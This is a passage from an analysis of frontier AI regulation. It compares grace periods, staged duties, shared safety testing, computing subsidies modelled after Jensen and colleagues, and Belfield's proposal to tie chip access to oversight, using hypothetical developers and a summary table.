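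A two-year delay is far shorter than the Montreal Protocol's ten, but it is still a long time to leave a powerful model poorly guarded. A delay makes more sense for writing a framework or hiring an auditor than for protecting model weights or reporting incidents. It also makes more sense for developers that cross a revenue threshold than for those that cross a compute threshold, since developers plan large training runs well in advance.

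Lawmakers could instead start Minor's heavier duties once the large developers have complied with theirs. Minor could then copy methods that have worked elsewhere, and Major would have a stronger reason to comply. In the shared-goods example, Major would gain 400 from complying if Minor also complied, instead of losing 350.

Minor, by contrast, would gain from any delay in certifying that Major had complied, because it does better while Major alone is bound. If the rule required every large developer to comply, a single one could cause such a delay. Veteran, for example, might not hurry, because it no longer competes at the frontier. A rule that required only most of them to comply, and set a final date in any case, would be harder to block. Under either rule, someone would have to decide what counts as compliance.

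### Shared testing for small developers

A test for dangerous capabilities costs much more to design than to repeat. Suppose the design costs $10 million and each test of a model costs $200,000. Ten developers working separately would spend $102 million in total, while a shared service would cost them $12 million, or $1.2 million each. Tailor would spend 4% of its yearly revenue instead of a third.

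*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that an insurance requirement could concentrate safety research in a single body, so that developers would share its upfront costs. A shared tester could also pass good methods from one company to another, as Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to do.

Skilled evaluators are scarce, however. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time evaluating frontier AI safety at specialized organizations. A new service would at first have to recruit from this group, and someone would have to decide which models it tested first. Auditors who depend on the companies they examine for money may also be tempted to approve everything, so Brundage and colleagues list other sources of funding, such as an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, without choosing one.

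Shared testing would be available to all three developers without changing any developer's tier. It would lower the cost of meeting a heavier tier's duties, which would weaken the incentive to stay below the line. Minor might still decline a free test if a bad result would bring expensive duties, so the service would work best where testing was compulsory.

### Computing prices that reward safety

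Offering small developers cheap computing, a possible extension of shared testing, can backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is p = BX_p^β and safety is s = AX_s^α p^−θ. X_p and X_s are the computing devoted to each, A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how quickly computing improves safety and performance, respectively. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and s is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one.

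Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper computing leads a developer to use four times as much of it for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work also doubles s, but the greater performance then divides s by 2^θ.

| θ | s before | s after | Chance of avoiding disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.7 | Rises from 80% to 85% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Stays at 80% |
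| 1.5 | 4 | 2.8 | Falls from 80% to 74% |

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which equals 1 here. They cite only limited evidence on how safety improves with computing, so nobody can say with confidence whether taxing or subsidizing computing would be safer.

They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored developer can devote its cheap computing to safety. A small subsidy, however, can make disaster more likely. When greater capability makes safety much harder, helping the less productive developer catch up is harmful, because two closely matched rivals both put less into safety. Cheap computing for Minor might therefore increase the danger, even though direct help with its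 security would reduce it.

Subsidizing a careful developer usually helps if that developer takes the difficulty of safety much more seriously than its rivals do, but it often does harm if the difference is small. A government would therefore have to judge both which developer is more careful and by how much.

Under the model, the better policy is often to subsidize the leader, which is awkward. Few legislatures would give Major cheap computing to keep Minor from catching up, and if one did, critics would be right that safety rules protect large companies. The model also assumes that no developer enters or leaves the race. A discount only for computing used in safety tests would avoid some of these problems, but the seller would need to verify how the customer used it.

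### Chips for developers that join

A government could also restrict access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only companies that accept oversight should be able to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. This rule would apply to Minor regardless of its revenue. It would affect Veteran only if Veteran decided to train another large model, and it would not affect Tailor, which uses too little computing.

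The threat of losing access to chips gives a reluctant developer a reason to join. In the shared-goods example, Minor gains 225 by staying out while Major is bound, so it would do better to join if losing access would reduce its payoff by more than that. The threat would remain strong because, as Belfield points out, new generations of chips soon make a stockpile obsolete. Regulators could also monitor chip deliveries, which would give them evidence that didn't come from the developer.

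Belfield would extend the idea to countries through a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import large quantities of the best chips only if an international agency found that they regulated frontier AI properly. Governments would begin with a registry of chips, which Belfield thinks could start with reports from just six companies. They would then add random audits and features built into the chips. One such feature could verify a chip's location by timing its response to a coded signal. In earlier work, Belfield and his co-authors estimated that fewer than one chip in 400,000 would fall under the rules, so most buyers would be unaffected.

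Belfield discusses three objections. Restrictions encourage smuggling, homegrown chip industries and methods that need less computing power. Countries without access may resent a system that divides the world into those that may build powerful AI and those that may not. China may see the system as hostile. He replies that the export controls in force when he wrote already created these problems, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way back in.

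The plan also assumes that frontier AI will continue to need enormous concentrations of computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be much less attractive otherwise. An agency that can stop a company's training by withholding chips might use that power for political retaliation, a much larger risk than a dispute over whether a company's revenue is just above or below $500 million.

### Whom each proposal would reach

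| Proposal | Veteran | Minor | Tailor | What someone must measure | Where judgment enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present state laws | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Revenue and compute | Very little |
| 45 million users | Possibly covered | Not covered before release | Not covered | Monthly users | Who counts as a user |
| $1 billion in AI spending | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Spending, including affiliates' | What counts as AI research |
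| Within a year of the frontier | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it extends the model enough | Scores on general tests | Choice of tests, and how much is "enough" |
| A tenth of the largest run | Covered if judged at release | Covered | Not covered | Compute of every large run | Very little |
| Compute filter, then tests | Must test | Must test | Exempt unless the original run counts | Compute and test results | Choice of tests and passing marks |
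| Duties in steps | All steps | Base step | Exempt unless the base step ignores compute | Several lines instead of one | Which duties come first |
| Grace period | No change | More time if it crosses | No change | Date of crossing | Which duties can wait |
| Duties that wait for large developers | Must comply first | Heavier duties later | No change | Large developers' compliance | Who certifies it |
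| Shared testing | Cheaper tests | Cheaper tests | Cheaper tests | Cost and quality of tests | Whose model comes first |
| Computing prices | Little effect | Could help or harm safety | Little effect | How safety changes with performance | Whom to subsidize |
| Chips tied to joining | Only if it trains again | Must join | Not affected | Location and ownership of chips | Who counts as compliant |

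The spending line and the one-year test agree on Minor and Veteran, but only the one-year test would cover a company that matched the leaders while spending $200 million a year. It would miss a company that had spent $2 billion but not yet finished a model to test, which the spending line would cover. A law could apply to any developer that met either condition. Accountants could check spending each year, and regulators would need to argue about test scores only for the few developers that had reached the frontier cheaply.
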